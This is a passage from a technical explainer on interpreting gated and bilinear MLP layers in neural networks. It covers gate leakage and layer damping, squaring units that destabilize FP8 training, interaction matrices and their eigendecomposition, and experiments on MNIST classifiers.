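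Multiplication differs from a switch in how the output responds to the gate reading. Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the linear reading is −1, so the SwiGLU output is −1.76. Doubling the linear reading doubles the output to −3.52, as it would with a switch. Doubling the gate reading gives −3.93, whereas a switch would leave the output unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze report the largest outputs and the passages they occurred in, but they did not measure how the output changes with the gate reading on ordinary text. Their description, in which the gate sets a condition and the linear reading sets the amount, fits a switch with a graded input as well as it fits multiplication.

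### From enrichment to depletion

The mix of classes changes with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all units fall outside the orthogonal output class, but in layers 7 to 11 the share reaches half. More than 80 percent of these units are conditional enrichment units. Late layers have fewer units outside the orthogonal output class, and those are often depletion or proportional change units. In all twelve models, the median of cos(v, p) is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end. In GPT-2, an older model with GELU units and no gates, earlier researchers found the opposite order, with most depletion-like units in early layers.

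Gerstner and Schütze connect this shift to an existing proposal that language models first gather information related to the words in the text and later discard whatever does not help predict the next token. Some early units in OLMo-7B look like the first stage. For example, one unit in layer 4 responds to the word "Italy." It has *Italy* and *Rome* among the top tokens of its gate and linear weights, and *Italy* among those of its output weights. Gerstner and Schütze call most of these additional analyses quick and dirty, and they had not yet tested the proposal by removing units.

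They also found that v and p almost never coincide. The large group of conditional enrichment units has cosines well below 1, so the typical unit adds both more of what it reads and something related to it, such as *Dublin* for *Ireland*.

These names all describe what a unit does when its gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool that shows example texts for each combination of signs of the two readings. They report a strong negative correlation between cos(v, p) and how often the gate reading is positive, so the units most suited to enrichment tend to have their gates open least often.

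### What passes through a closed gate

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured ten gated models with up to 8 billion parameters. At a given token, 62 to 83 percent of gates were closed, depending on the model. They also calculated what the small negative values of closed SiLU and GELU gates add up to across a layer.

Suppose, leaving out normalization, that a unit's linear and output weights both have length 1 and point along *review*, and that the stream contains *review* at strength 2. If the gate reading is 1, the unit adds SiLU(1) × 2 = 1.46 to the strength of *review*. If the gate reading is −1, the unit is closed and adds SiLU(−1) × 2 = −0.54, which lowers the strength to 1.46. If the strength were −2 instead, the closed unit would add 0.54 and raise it to −1.46, so a closed enrichment unit moves the feature towards zero from either side.

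A layer has thousands of such units, each with its own direction. In the middle layers, between 53 and 91 percent of units have linear and output weights that point at least slightly the same way, and most gates are closed. The units with open gates do not make up for this, because some amplify what they read and others oppose it, and in seven of the ten models the two groups roughly cancel. Dam and Gopalakrishnan estimate that when one layer adds a vector to the residual stream, the next gated MLP layer adds a component in the opposite direction that is, averaged over directions, 15 to 46 percent as large. Between a fifth and a third of individual directions grow instead.

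The effect explains an earlier observation. In 2025, Patrawala and colleagues had found that in many language models each layer's addition to the stream, or write, points partly against the previous layer's write. They suggested that one layer proposes features and the next rejects the unsuitable ones. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by removing the previous write from the input of the next MLP layer and measuring what changed. If w is the previous write, the next layer's own write along w, in units of the length of w, is

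A + C − D.

A is what the attention layer writes along w. C, called co-writing, is what the MLP layer writes along w when w is missing from its input. D, called damping, is how much less the MLP layer writes along w when w is present. Suppose w has length 10, attention contributes nothing, and the MLP layer writes 1.5 along w without w in its input and −1.5 with it. Then C = 1.5/10 = 0.15, D = 3/10 = 0.30, and the total A + C − D is −0.15, so the two layers partly cancel.

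These numbers are close to those for OLMo-1B. Over its training, from 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens, co-writing stayed between 0.12 and 0.175 while damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304. The layers began to cancel once damping exceeded the other two terms. In all ten gated models, closed units with aligned linear and output weights accounted for most or all of the damping.

In every gated model, the next layer damped the previous layer's write at the same token slightly less than that layer's write from a different token. If the next layer were rejecting particular features, it should have damped the write at the same token more than other vectors. After the researchers subtracted each layer's average write, the damping was also within 9 percent of the damping of a random direction in nine of the ten models. They tested directions rather than individual features, so the next layer might still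 treat a few features differently.

### Removing the leak

To test whether the leak causes the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for another 249 million tokens. They multiplied the activation function's output for every closed gate by a factor that fell gradually from 1 to 0, so closed gates passed nothing for the last 118 million tokens. They also trained a control copy on the same text in the same order, with its activation function unchanged.

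| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Cosine between adjacent layers' writes | Damping D | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.184 | 0.336 | not given |
| After, leak removed | +0.021 | −0.002 | 2.888 |
| After, control | −0.170 | 0.320 | 2.723 |

The cancellation disappeared along with the leak, and three repetitions with different data orders agreed closely. The loss was 0.165 nats higher, so the model gave the actual next token about 15 percent less probability on (geometric) average. The gap was still narrowing when training stopped. A single run with Llama-3.2-1B had the same outcome. The cosine went from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the control, and the loss was 0.341 nats higher.

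Models trained without the leak from the start seem less affected by its absence. At 51 million parameters, such models had 32 percent of the normal damping and reached a loss of 3.439, compared with 3.441 for normal SwiGLU models. With only two runs per version, a difference below about 0.01 nats would not have been detectable. None of the models at this size showed any cancellation, so the comparison concerns only the damping.

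Leakage contradicts the simplest version of the switch account, in which a closed gate passes nothing. It is not good evidence that gated units multiply features, either. SiLU varies so little over moderately negative gate pre-activations that a closed unit acts there much like a linear unit with a small negative coefficient, and the gate's input has little effect on the result.

### Closed gates with specific effects

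Some individual units seem to have a specific role when closed. The depletion unit for *again* has an output weight that points towards *again* and two input weights, g and v, that point away from it. Since g and v have a cosine of 0.72, one would expect the gate and linear readings to have the same sign most of the time. However, Gerstner and Schütze found with GLUScope that the gate reading was positive and the linear reading negative at 67.7 percent of tokens. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead," and the unit was suppressing *again*. Predicting a unit's behavior from the angles between its weights alone can therefore mislead.

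At 17.3 percent of tokens both readings were negative, which happens when both weights indicate that *again* is likely. The small negative gate value times the negative linear reading is positive, so the unit adds *again*. The strongest examples included the word "once," as in "once again." A unit classified as depletion by its weights therefore reinforces its word when its gate is closed. If a closed gate passed nothing, the unit would neither add nor remove the word. This evidence comes from reading example texts for a single unit. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, *Weakening neurons* (2026), another paper from Gerstner's group, finds more generally that units with opposed linear and output weights have a strong effect when their gate readings are negative.

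Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) provide the best causal evidence in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They ranked the units of each layer by how far the distribution of their gate readings departs from a bell curve. In the top 1 percent of units, they set only the negative gate readings to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, this sharply reduced performance on tests in which a model should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Doing the same to an equal number of random units reduced performance much less.

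For a stricter control, they applied the change to the units with the most bell-shaped distributions until the overall loss had risen by the same amount. This took about 20 to 50 percent of all units, depending on the model, and left grammar largely intact. In Llama, the control raised the error on questions about science, common sense and reading by an average of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the change to the top 1 percent.

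A small group of units therefore still contributes when its gates are closed. Kong and colleagues also found that these units give similar inputs widely separated negative gate readings, which suggests that the size of a negative reading carries information. But setting the readings to zero removes both their average effect and their variation. Replacing each closed unit's gate value with its own average would remove the variation but keep the average effect, and only a loss of performance in that test would show that differences among negative readings matter.

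### Are large gate readings necessary?

On the positive side, a factor and a switch make different predictions for large readings. Ge and colleagues trained small language models with a gate function that does not keep growing. Their MemGLU layer replaces SiLU(z) with a constant times

tanh(z) / cosh(z).

Without the constant, this function rises to 0.5 at z = 0.88, then falls to 0.26 at z = 2 and 0.04 at z = 4. A very large gate reading therefore closes the gate again. The researchers chose the constant so that, at the start of training, gate values had the same typical size as in SwiGLU.

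MemGLU did about as well as SwiGLU. Its final loss was 0.11 percent lower at 9 million parameters and 0.12 percent higher at 30 million, with three runs per version at each size. MemGLU models still produced gate readings above 0.88, but these accounted for only 12 and 9 percent of the summed squares of the units' products, compared with about half in SwiGLU.

This shows that a small language model does not need gate values that grow without limit, but not that it can do without multiplication. Near zero, tanh(z)/cosh(z) is almost equal to z, so a MemGLU unit with a weak gate reading is nearly bilinear, more so than a SwiGLU unit with the same reading. MemGLU also differs from SwiGLU for negative z, where its function takes the same values as for positive z with the sign flipped, while SwiGLU's has only a shallow dip. The effects of limiting the gate values and changing the negative side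 could have offset each other.

Ge and colleagues also altered the gates of SwiGLU models after training. Removing large positive gate values raised the loss by 0.40 nats in the smaller models and 0.96 in the larger ones, while capping them raised it by only 0.03 and 0.12. A capped gate stays open but has the same value for strong and very strong readings, so this comparison nearly separates the two accounts. Most of the damage came from closing gates that should have been open, which is consistent with the switch account. The rest came from losing the gradation, and it was about four times as large in the larger models. The experiment covered only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so this difference may not extend to larger models.

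The MemGLU results, like those from the models trained without a leak, suggest that a model adapts to whatever gate function it is trained with. Damaging a trained SwiGLU model shows what that model relies on, which may be more than the task requires.

### Units that square one feature

The clearest sign of the gate acting as a multiplicative factor comes from research on numerical stability. In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained models with FP8, an 8-bit number format that saves memory and time but covers only a narrow range of values. Their Llama 2 7B run diverged after about 220 billion tokens. The researchers found isolated, very large activations that had appeared late in training, and traced them to SwiGLU units whose gate and linear weights had become aligned. Each of these units roughly squared a single projection of its input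 when the gate's input was large and positive.

They prove that this alignment must occur under certain conditions. Training has to reach a point where the gradient is zero, with a penalty of strength μ on the squared size of the weights. The sigmoid in SiLU also has to be flat at the gate reading of every training example, meaning that each gate is either wide open or firmly closed. The unit is then an exact product wherever it is open, and the training equations treat g and v alike:

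M g = −μ v and M v = −μ g.

Here M is a symmetric matrix that sums x xᵀ over the training examples, each weighted by the sigmoid and by how strongly the loss depends on the unit's output. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

M(g + v) = −μ(g + v) and M(g − v) = μ(g − v).

If neither g + v nor g − v is zero, M must scale one direction by μ and another by exactly −μ, which would be a coincidence. Otherwise v equals g or −g, so the unit computes a square or the negative of a square.

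Probably few real units meet the condition on the sigmoid. In the small SwiGLU models of Ge and colleagues, few gate readings exceeded 0.88, where the sigmoid is still far from flat. Consistent with this, strongly aligned g and v are rare in OLMo-7B, and Sun and colleagues found only a few squaring units behind the extreme values in Llama 2 7B. Though rare, such units can produce outputs large enough to derail a training run.

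Doubling the input roughly quadruples the output of Fishman and colleagues' aligned units, whereas it would only double the output if the gate simply switched the linear reading on. In these units, the strength of the gate reading does multiply the linear reading, but both readings measure the same feature. The evidence is weaker for two different features, because none of these studies varied the two strengths independently inside a language model and checked whether a unit's output followed their product.

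## How are feature interactions read from the weights of a bilinear layer?

Because a bilinear layer has no gate to measure, the product of each unit's two readings expands into coefficients that are the same for every input, as the example with two features showed. The analysis concerns the combined effect of a layer's thousands of units on a given output, so it starts by gathering all their coefficients into one matrix.

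### The interaction matrix

The gate reading g · x is the sum of gᵢxᵢ over all entries i of the input, and the linear reading is the sum of vⱼxⱼ. Multiplying the two sums gives one term for every pair of entries:

(g · x)(v · x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢvⱼ xᵢxⱼ.

The coefficients form a square matrix, written gvᵀ, with gᵢvⱼ in row i and column j. For any square matrix M, xᵀMx is the sum of M's entries, each multiplied by the two entries of x that match its row and column. The unit's product is therefore xᵀ(gvᵀ)x. For example, if g = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1), the matrix has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). For x = (2, 1), the readings are 4 and 7, and their product is 28. The sum over the matrix entries is also 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 + 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28.

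To get from one unit to the layer, choose a direction u in the output, such as the direction of an output feature. A unit writes along its output weight p, so it contributes to u in proportion to u · p. If k numbers the units, the layer's output along u is

Σₖ (u · pₖ)(gₖ · x)(vₖ · x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ (u · pₖ) gₖvₖᵀ.

Pearce and colleagues call Q the interaction matrix for u. It contains only the net effect of the units. For example, a unit that computes (a + c)(b + d) produces the desired ab + cd plus two unwanted terms, ad and cb. A second unit that computes (a − c)(b − d) produces the same unwanted terms with the opposite sign. Half the sum of the two units is exactly ab + cd, so ad and cb don't appear in Q even though both units produce them.

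Because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, the entries Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ multiply the same product, and only their sum affects the output. In the numerical example, the entries 1 and 6 both multiply x₁x₂, so replacing each with 3.5 leaves the output unchanged. Pearce and colleagues average every such pair, which makes Q symmetric. The part they discard, here −2.5 and 2.5, cancels for every x.

The symmetric version also has the advantage of being unique. Swapping g and v in a unit swaps the 1 and the 6 without changing the function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use a standard result from algebra to show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric coefficients agree. The example unit outputs 3 for x = (1, 0), 2 for (0, 1) and 12 for (1, 1). The first two outputs are the diagonal entries of the symmetric matrix Q, and half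 of 12 − 3 − 2 gives the off-diagonal entry, 3.5. Because the outputs fix every entry, Q is the same whichever weights training found for the function.

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) describe interaction matrices as Hessians, which are matrices of second derivatives, though strictly the Hessian is twice the interaction matrix Q. The Hessian is the same at every input in a bilinear layer, but changes with the input x in a SwiGLU layer. In a standard ReLU layer, it is zero wherever it is defined.

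### The bilinear tensor

Each entry of the output vector has its own interaction matrix. Stacking these matrices gives the bilinear tensor B, a three-way array in which

Bₘᵢⱼ = ½ Σₖ pₖₘ (gₖᵢvₖⱼ + gₖⱼvₖᵢ)

is the weight of xᵢxⱼ in output entry m. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed describing the layer this way. Although the layer is not linear in x, it is linear in the products xᵢxⱼ, so the tools of linear algebra apply to B. To get the interaction matrix for a direction u, one multiplies each stacked matrix by the matching entry of u and adds them up. In practice one can compute Q straight from the weights and never store B.

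That helps, because B is large. Pearce and colleagues trained a small language model whose stream has 512 entries and whose MLP layers have 2,048 units each. An interaction matrix for such a layer has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries. Because the matrix is symmetric, only 131,328 of these are distinct, 512 for squares and 130,816 for products of two different stream entries. All 512 outputs together have about 67 million coefficients. These are computed from only about 3.1 million weights, three vectors of 512 entries for each unit, so they cannot all vary independently. The layer could produce any single interaction matrix with 512 units, but all 512 outputs share the same 2,048 units.

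### What biases add

Without biases, every term in the output is a product of two entries of x. Such a layer cannot pass on a single feature in proportion to its strength. Adding a constant to each reading changes this:

(g · x + c)(v · x + d) = (g · x)(v · x) + (d g + c v) · x + cd.

The biases c and d in a bilinear unit (a + c)(b + d) can add linear terms as well as a constant, whereas an output bias in a standard layer adds only a constant. With c = 1 and d = 0, the unit computes (a + 1)b = ab + b, so it outputs b even when a is absent.

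We can include the constants c and d in the readings by prepending 1 to x, c to g, and d to v. Q then gains one row and one column. The entry where they meet holds the constant term, and their other entries hold the linear terms. Everything below works the same way on this larger matrix.

Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so did not hurt performance. The exception was a network that had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a target, which requires a threshold. They add that training often makes poor use of biases and instead learns quadratic expressions that stay roughly constant over the data. In a model without biases, a direction in the residual stream that has nearly the same strength at every token may also substitute for a bias, because a product with that direction is nearly linear in the other factor.

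### When input and output features are known

Sixty-seven million coefficients for pairs of stream entries explain little, because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. Pearce and colleagues describe three procedures for making the tensor more readable, and which one applies depends on what the interpreter already knows.

| Known beforehand | Procedure | Result for a stream of 512 entries |
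|---|---|---|
| Input and output features | Transformation into the feature basis | One coefficient for each pair of input features, per output feature |
| Output features only | Eigendecomposition | Up to 512 squared readings per output feature |
| No features | Higher-order singular value decomposition | Up to 512 output directions, each with its own interaction matrix |

With both sets of features in hand, one can replace pairs of entries with pairs of features. If the input is x = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, where each s is the strength of a feature with direction f, then

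xᵀQx = Σₘ Σₙ (fₘᵀQfₙ) sₘsₙ.

Each pair of different features m and n appears twice in this sum, once in each order, so the coefficient of their product is 2fₘᵀQfₙ. The coefficient of feature m's square is fₘᵀQfₘ. Sharkey used this form to argue that bilinear layers build their outputs from pairs of features.

In language models the features usually come from SAEs. An SAE measures the strength of each feature along an encoder direction and rebuilds the vector from decoder directions. Pearce and colleagues take the input features from the decoder of an SAE on the layer's input, and use the encoder directions of an SAE on its output as the vectors u. For their model with 512-entry vectors, they trained SAEs with four times as many features, or 2,048, which gives each output feature about 2.1 million coefficients. These SAEs allow only 30 features to be active on a token, so at most 465 of the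 coefficients matter for that token, 435 for products of two different features and 30 for squares.

This procedure is only partly based on weights, because finding out which features occur together requires running text through the model. It also inherits the SAE's errors, since whatever the input SAE fails to reconstruct still enters the layer and interacts with every feature there. On the output side, the SAEs keep only the 30 largest strengths, so whether an output feature is active depends on all the other output features, even though the formula for its reading contains only pairs of input features.

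The explanation also depends on the choice of dictionary. The features in the earlier example were French, (1, 0), legal document, (0, 1), and formal tone, (0.6, 0.8). If a layer outputs the product of the two entries of x, its output for x = (2, 0.5) is 1. If the SAE decomposes x into 2 French plus 0.5 legal document, the whole output comes from the interaction between French and legal document. But x also equals 1.625 French plus 0.625 formal tone. The coefficient is 0.8 for French with formal tone and 0.48 for formal tone with itself, so these interactions contribute 0.81 and 0.19 of the output, respectively. Both decompositions give the output exactly. The weights determine the coefficient for any pair of directions, but not which directions are the features.

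### When only output features are known

Often an interpreter knows which output matters but has no list of input features. For one output direction, the interaction matrix itself supplies a set of input directions. An eigenvector of Q is a direction e that Q only stretches, shrinks or reverses, so that Qe = λe for some number λ, its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with 512 rows has 512 eigenvectors at right angles to each other, all with real eigenvalues. If each has length 1, the output along u becomes

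xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + … + λ₅₁₂(e₅₁₂ · x)².

Each term contains the square of a single reading and no products of different readings, so one can examine each eigenvector's contribution separately. Eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues can only raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues can only lower it. If the layer has biases, each reading also has a constant added before squaring. Finding the eigenvectors requires no data.

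The smallest example is a layer that multiplies two features. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are at right angles, x = a f₁ + b f₂, and the output along u is ab. Writing the matrix row by row in the coordinates (a, b), we have

Q = ½ [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½). The eigenvectors therefore lie along f₁ + f₂, with eigenvalue ½, and f₁ − f₂, with eigenvalue −½. Scaled to length 1, they have the readings (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and the sum of their contributions is

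½ × (a + b)²/2 − ½ × (a − b)²/2 = ab.

ReLU and GELU layers can build products from this identity. For a = 3 and b = 2, the contributions are 6.25 and −0.25, which add up to 6. For a = 3 and b = 0, they are 2.25 and −2.25, which cancel.

An interaction between two features appears as a pair of opposite eigenvalues, and neither eigenvector is one of the features. If the features are French and legal document, the positive eigenvector responds to French legal documents, but also to any strongly French text, and the negative eigenvector removes the second response. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would take the unit for a detector of either property. Keeping only that eigenvector also approximates the interaction poorly. If a and b are independent standard normal variables, the average of (ab)² is 1, and dropping the negative eigenvector gives an average squared error of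 0.75. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that one can compute such averages from the weights alone if the inputs follow this kind of distribution.

### Reading eigenvalues backwards

Inferring a product from a pair of opposite eigenvalues is less safe. A layer that computes a² − b² has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but its eigenvectors are f₁ and f₂ themselves, and the two features do not interact. Up to a factor of two, this function is the product rotated by 45 degrees. The double-checking example with g = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) has the same problem. Its interaction matrix is exactly the Q above, yet its positive eigenvector is the one concept that the unit detects.

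In fact, any single bilinear unit whose g and v are at right angles produces a pair of equal and opposite eigenvalues. For a unit that writes with strength 1 along u, the two eigenvalues are

½(g · v + ‖g‖‖v‖) and ½(g · v − ‖g‖‖v‖).

A unit with weight vectors g and v has the symmetric interaction matrix ½(gvᵀ + vgᵀ), which has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. If g and v have length 1 and a cosine of 0.1, these eigenvalues are 0.55 and −0.45. If g and v are equal vectors of length 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the unit computes a square. The two values therefore depend on the angle between the weight vectors and do not show how many features the unit combines.

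An interaction between two features does not always produce eigenvalues of opposite sign. The function a² + ab + b² contains a product, but its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, because the squared terms shift both upward. In general, the eigenvalues of sa² + c·ab + tb² have opposite signs only if c² > 4st.

Because squares behave like XOR, an eigenvector can also represent two unrelated types of input, one matching its positive entries and the other its negative entries. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) expect this to be common in language models, where inputs are sparse and the two types would rarely occur together and cancel.

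### Features that are not at right angles

Eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with different eigenvalues are always at right angles, even when the features are not. Suppose a layer adds the squares of two features, French and formal tone, whose unit direction vectors have a dot product of 0.6. The eigenvectors lie along the sum and difference of the two directions, with eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4 respectively. The eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue therefore combines both features equally, even though the layer squares each one separately.

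The problem remains when the two features are at right angles, because both eigenvalues are then 1 and any two perpendicular directions in their plane are valid eigenvectors. A computer will return one such pair, but small changes in the weights can make it return another. Superposition makes the problem worse, because 512 perpendicular directions cannot match more than 512 features. Pearce and colleagues expect the requirement that eigenvectors be perpendicular to hurt most when many eigenvalues are large. They suggest dictionary learning on the tensor itself to find directions that need not be perpendicular.

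### Choosing an output direction

Eigendecomposition also depends on a meaningful choice of u. In a network with one layer, the natural choices are the vectors that score the possible answers. Interaction matrices add and subtract like their directions, so one can also analyze a contrast between answers, as Pearce and colleagues point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*. In a small language model, the eigenvectors for the next word "swim" represented grammatical patterns that suit any verb. The researchers therefore subtracted the average direction of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb," from the direction for "swim" and decomposed the matrix for the difference.

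The middle layers of a deeper model have no answer vectors, so Pearce and colleagues use SAE features there, which they acknowledge depend on a dataset. The decomposition of Q is still exact, but the choice of Q depends on that dataset.

Each output feature has its own decomposition, whose eigenvectors are at right angles to each other but overlap with those of other features. If the output directions also overlap, adding up their contributions counts the shared part more than once. Pearce and colleagues correct for this with the pseudo-inverse, a generalization of the matrix inverse. They can then rebuild the whole tensor from the eigenvectors, provided that the output directions span the output space.

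### When no features are known

Without any features, one can also derive the output directions from the tensor itself. Sharkey had suggested a higher-order singular value decomposition for this, and Pearce and colleagues use a simple version of it. They flatten each output's interaction matrix into a row, so the tensor for the 512-entry model becomes a 512 × 262,144 matrix. An ordinary singular value decomposition then splits this matrix into at most 512 terms, each with an output direction, an interaction matrix, and a singular value that measures the term's size. The output directions are orthogonal, and one can decompose each interaction matrix into eigenvectors as before.

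Suppose a layer writes 3ab to its first output entry and 4ab to its second. Analyzing the entries separately gives two interaction matrices with two eigenvectors each. The singular value decomposition gives a single term, which writes 5ab along the direction (0.6, 0.8), showing that both entries depend on the same interaction. Pearce and colleagues applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits, where the largest term roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line from those with a horizontal one. They did not find the results much easier to interpret than those for individual digits, but expect the method to be more useful for networks with many outputs.

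Both decompositions rank their terms by size in the weights, which may not match their importance on real inputs. The reading is squared, so an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1 and a reading of 10 contributes 10 to the output, while one with eigenvalue 1 and a reading of 1 contributes 1. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues sometimes ranked eigenvectors by their average contribution over a dataset instead.

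### An exact description can be long

The full set of eigenvectors for all 512 output entries contains about 134 million numbers, over 40 times as many as the weights. The decomposition simplifies a layer only if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

An interaction matrix doesn't always reduce to a few interpretable eigenvectors. Suppose an output is the sum of 256 separate products, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + …, up to x₅₁₁x₅₁₂. Its interaction matrix has 256 eigenvalues of ½ and 256 of −½. None is small enough to drop, and because so many are equal, a computer can return eigenvectors that mix all 256 products. Someone who knew the right input features would still see at once that the function is simple, because only 256 of its 131,328 possible coefficients are nonzero when it is written in terms of the original entries.

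One could instead look for the shortest exact description and let its directions overlap. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) describes the canonical polyadic decomposition, which writes a tensor as a sum of terms that each multiply one vector per axis. A bilinear layer's weights already have this form before symmetrization, with one term per hidden unit, made of p, g and v. Finding the smallest possible number of terms is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Some tensors have no best approximation with a given number of terms.

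The shortest description could still be unique even if its directions overlap. Tarasov and colleagues give a condition that guarantees uniqueness, but a description with 2,048 terms on vectors of 512 entries cannot meet it. The condition would require three numbers, one per axis, to add up to at least 4,098, but each is at most 512, so their sum cannot exceed 1,536. The description might be unique anyway, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Eigendecomposition and singular value decomposition avoid these difficulties by requiring directions to be at right angles, but that requirement is also why their directions may fail to match the features.

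## What has this reading found in trained bilinear networks?

Researchers have to train bilinear networks to find out whether a few eigenvalues dominate and whether their eigenvectors correspond to anything recognizable, because the algebra guarantees neither. Pearce and colleagues started with small image classifiers, because one can display an input direction as a picture.

### Strokes and edges

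The classifiers sort small images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (ten kinds of clothing). Each consists of a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer, and a linear readout with one vector per class. Using a digit's readout vector as the output direction u gives an interaction matrix whose eigenvectors show which patterns raise or lower that digit's score. Because the embedding is linear, each eigenvector corresponds to an image with positive and negative regions.

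For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The first two positive eigenvectors pick out the horizontal stroke at the top of the 5, at different positions, and the next two pick out the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are less intuitive, but they generally show strokes that would make the image not a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. For the 4, the first negative eigenvector covers a region that, if filled in, would most likely turn the digit into a 9.

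On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors respond to edges in particular places, such as the gap between two trouser legs. Squares are suited to detecting edges because they behave like XOR, giving a large output when only one side of an edge is bright.

Some eigenvectors are harder to interpret. In an image model from *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which 4s have and 1s lack, so Pearce and colleagues expect the two eigenvectors to cancel on a 4. The second positive eigenvector for the 1 was a mild case of one eigenvector standing for two types of input, since it represented one slant in its positive region and another in its negative region.

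Negative eigenvectors can also determine a classification. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors raised the scores for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified the image as a 5 because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score for 5 the least.

### Retraining, truncation and noise

Over five runs, Pearce and colleagues found that the top eigenvectors of networks of the same size had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, with higher similarities for larger networks. This consistency matters because eigenvectors that differed with every training run would be a poor guide to the task. Two random directions in the 784-pixel input space would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, but that baseline is easy to beat because all the networks learned from the same digits. Size matters more in the earlier paper, where the top eigenvectors of a network with 30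 dimensions and one with 300 had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6.

Deleting all but the top eigenvectors and measuring accuracy shows how much of the layer they account for. In the 300-dimensional network, keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. The later paper reports a drop of 0.01 percent with only a handful. Deleting eigenvectors changes the network's computation, so these results are better evidence than a picture that looks like a stroke. But even linear models can solve MNIST, as Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. The small number of important eigenvectors may therefore reflect the task as much as the layer.

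Training choices also affect the eigenvectors. Without regularization, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the border that few images use, a sign of overfitting. Adding Gaussian noise to the input images removed these weights and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Dropout made little difference, and shifting or rotating the training images left the border artifacts in place.

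Pearce and colleagues describe the effect of noise on the eigenvalues inconsistently. They write in the main text that noise leaves fewer important eigenvalues, but measurements in an appendix show that it increases their number while making the eigenvectors more specialized. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does reduce the number. In the earlier paper, a network trained with both noise and weight decay was as accurate as an unregularized one but had much cleaner eigenvectors, so good performance doesn't ensure readable weights, even in a bilinear network.

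### A known target and a deliberate mistake

It is easy to see what one hopes to see in pictures of strokes, so a task with a known answer is a better test. Stephen Casper published such a task in 2023, challenging interpretability researchers to work out the rule a network uses to label MNIST images. The network labels an image "true" if it closely resembles either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image, and "false" otherwise. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge by combining methods, using the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

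The decomposition does not work on Casper's original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels. They decomposed the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. Its eigenvector was positive on the target's bright pixels and negative elsewhere. The target and its negative image have large dot products with this eigenvector, with opposite signs, and squaring makes both outputs large. A learned bias set the threshold. The few eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data, and stronger regularization removed them.

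The method recovered the rule from the weights alone, but the rule is almost exactly what one squared reading computes. The test therefore shows that training can find a simple quadratic solution when one exists. A rule that needed a sharp cutoff on several properties would be harder for both the network and the interpreter.

Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to construct adversarial masks, patterns that make the network misclassify an image when added to it. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 to an image would also change the readings of other digits' eigenvectors that overlap with it. They therefore used the pseudo-inverse of the top ten positive eigenvectors to find a mask that changes one reading without changing the other nine.

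Suppose the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first eigenvector to an image raises the first reading by 1 and the second by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) instead also raises the first reading by 1 but leaves the second unchanged, because 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Such a mask need not resemble the eigenvector, and the mask for the 3 does not look like a 3.

The masks lowered accuracy and pushed images towards the chosen digit much more than random rearrangements of the same pixels did, even in a network trained with noise. For an unregularized network, a mask restricted to border pixels was enough. Constructing the masks required no training and no running of images through the network, although deciding which pixels count as the border did use the dataset. This is causal evidence that the eigenvectors affect the classification. It is less direct evidence that they are readable, since a direction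 can affect the output without having a meaning a person would recognize.

### More layers, other datasets and other groups

In a two-layer MNIST network, the second layer's eigenvectors are combinations of first-layer outputs, so one can decompose the first layer again for each of them. Pearce and colleagues typically found one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue per digit in the second layer. For the 6, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue led back to sharp lines typical of a 6, and the one with the negative eigenvalue to vague shapes resembling a 6. They suggest, but did not test, that an image only roughly resembling a 6 activates the vague pattern but not the sharp one, which lowers its score for 6.

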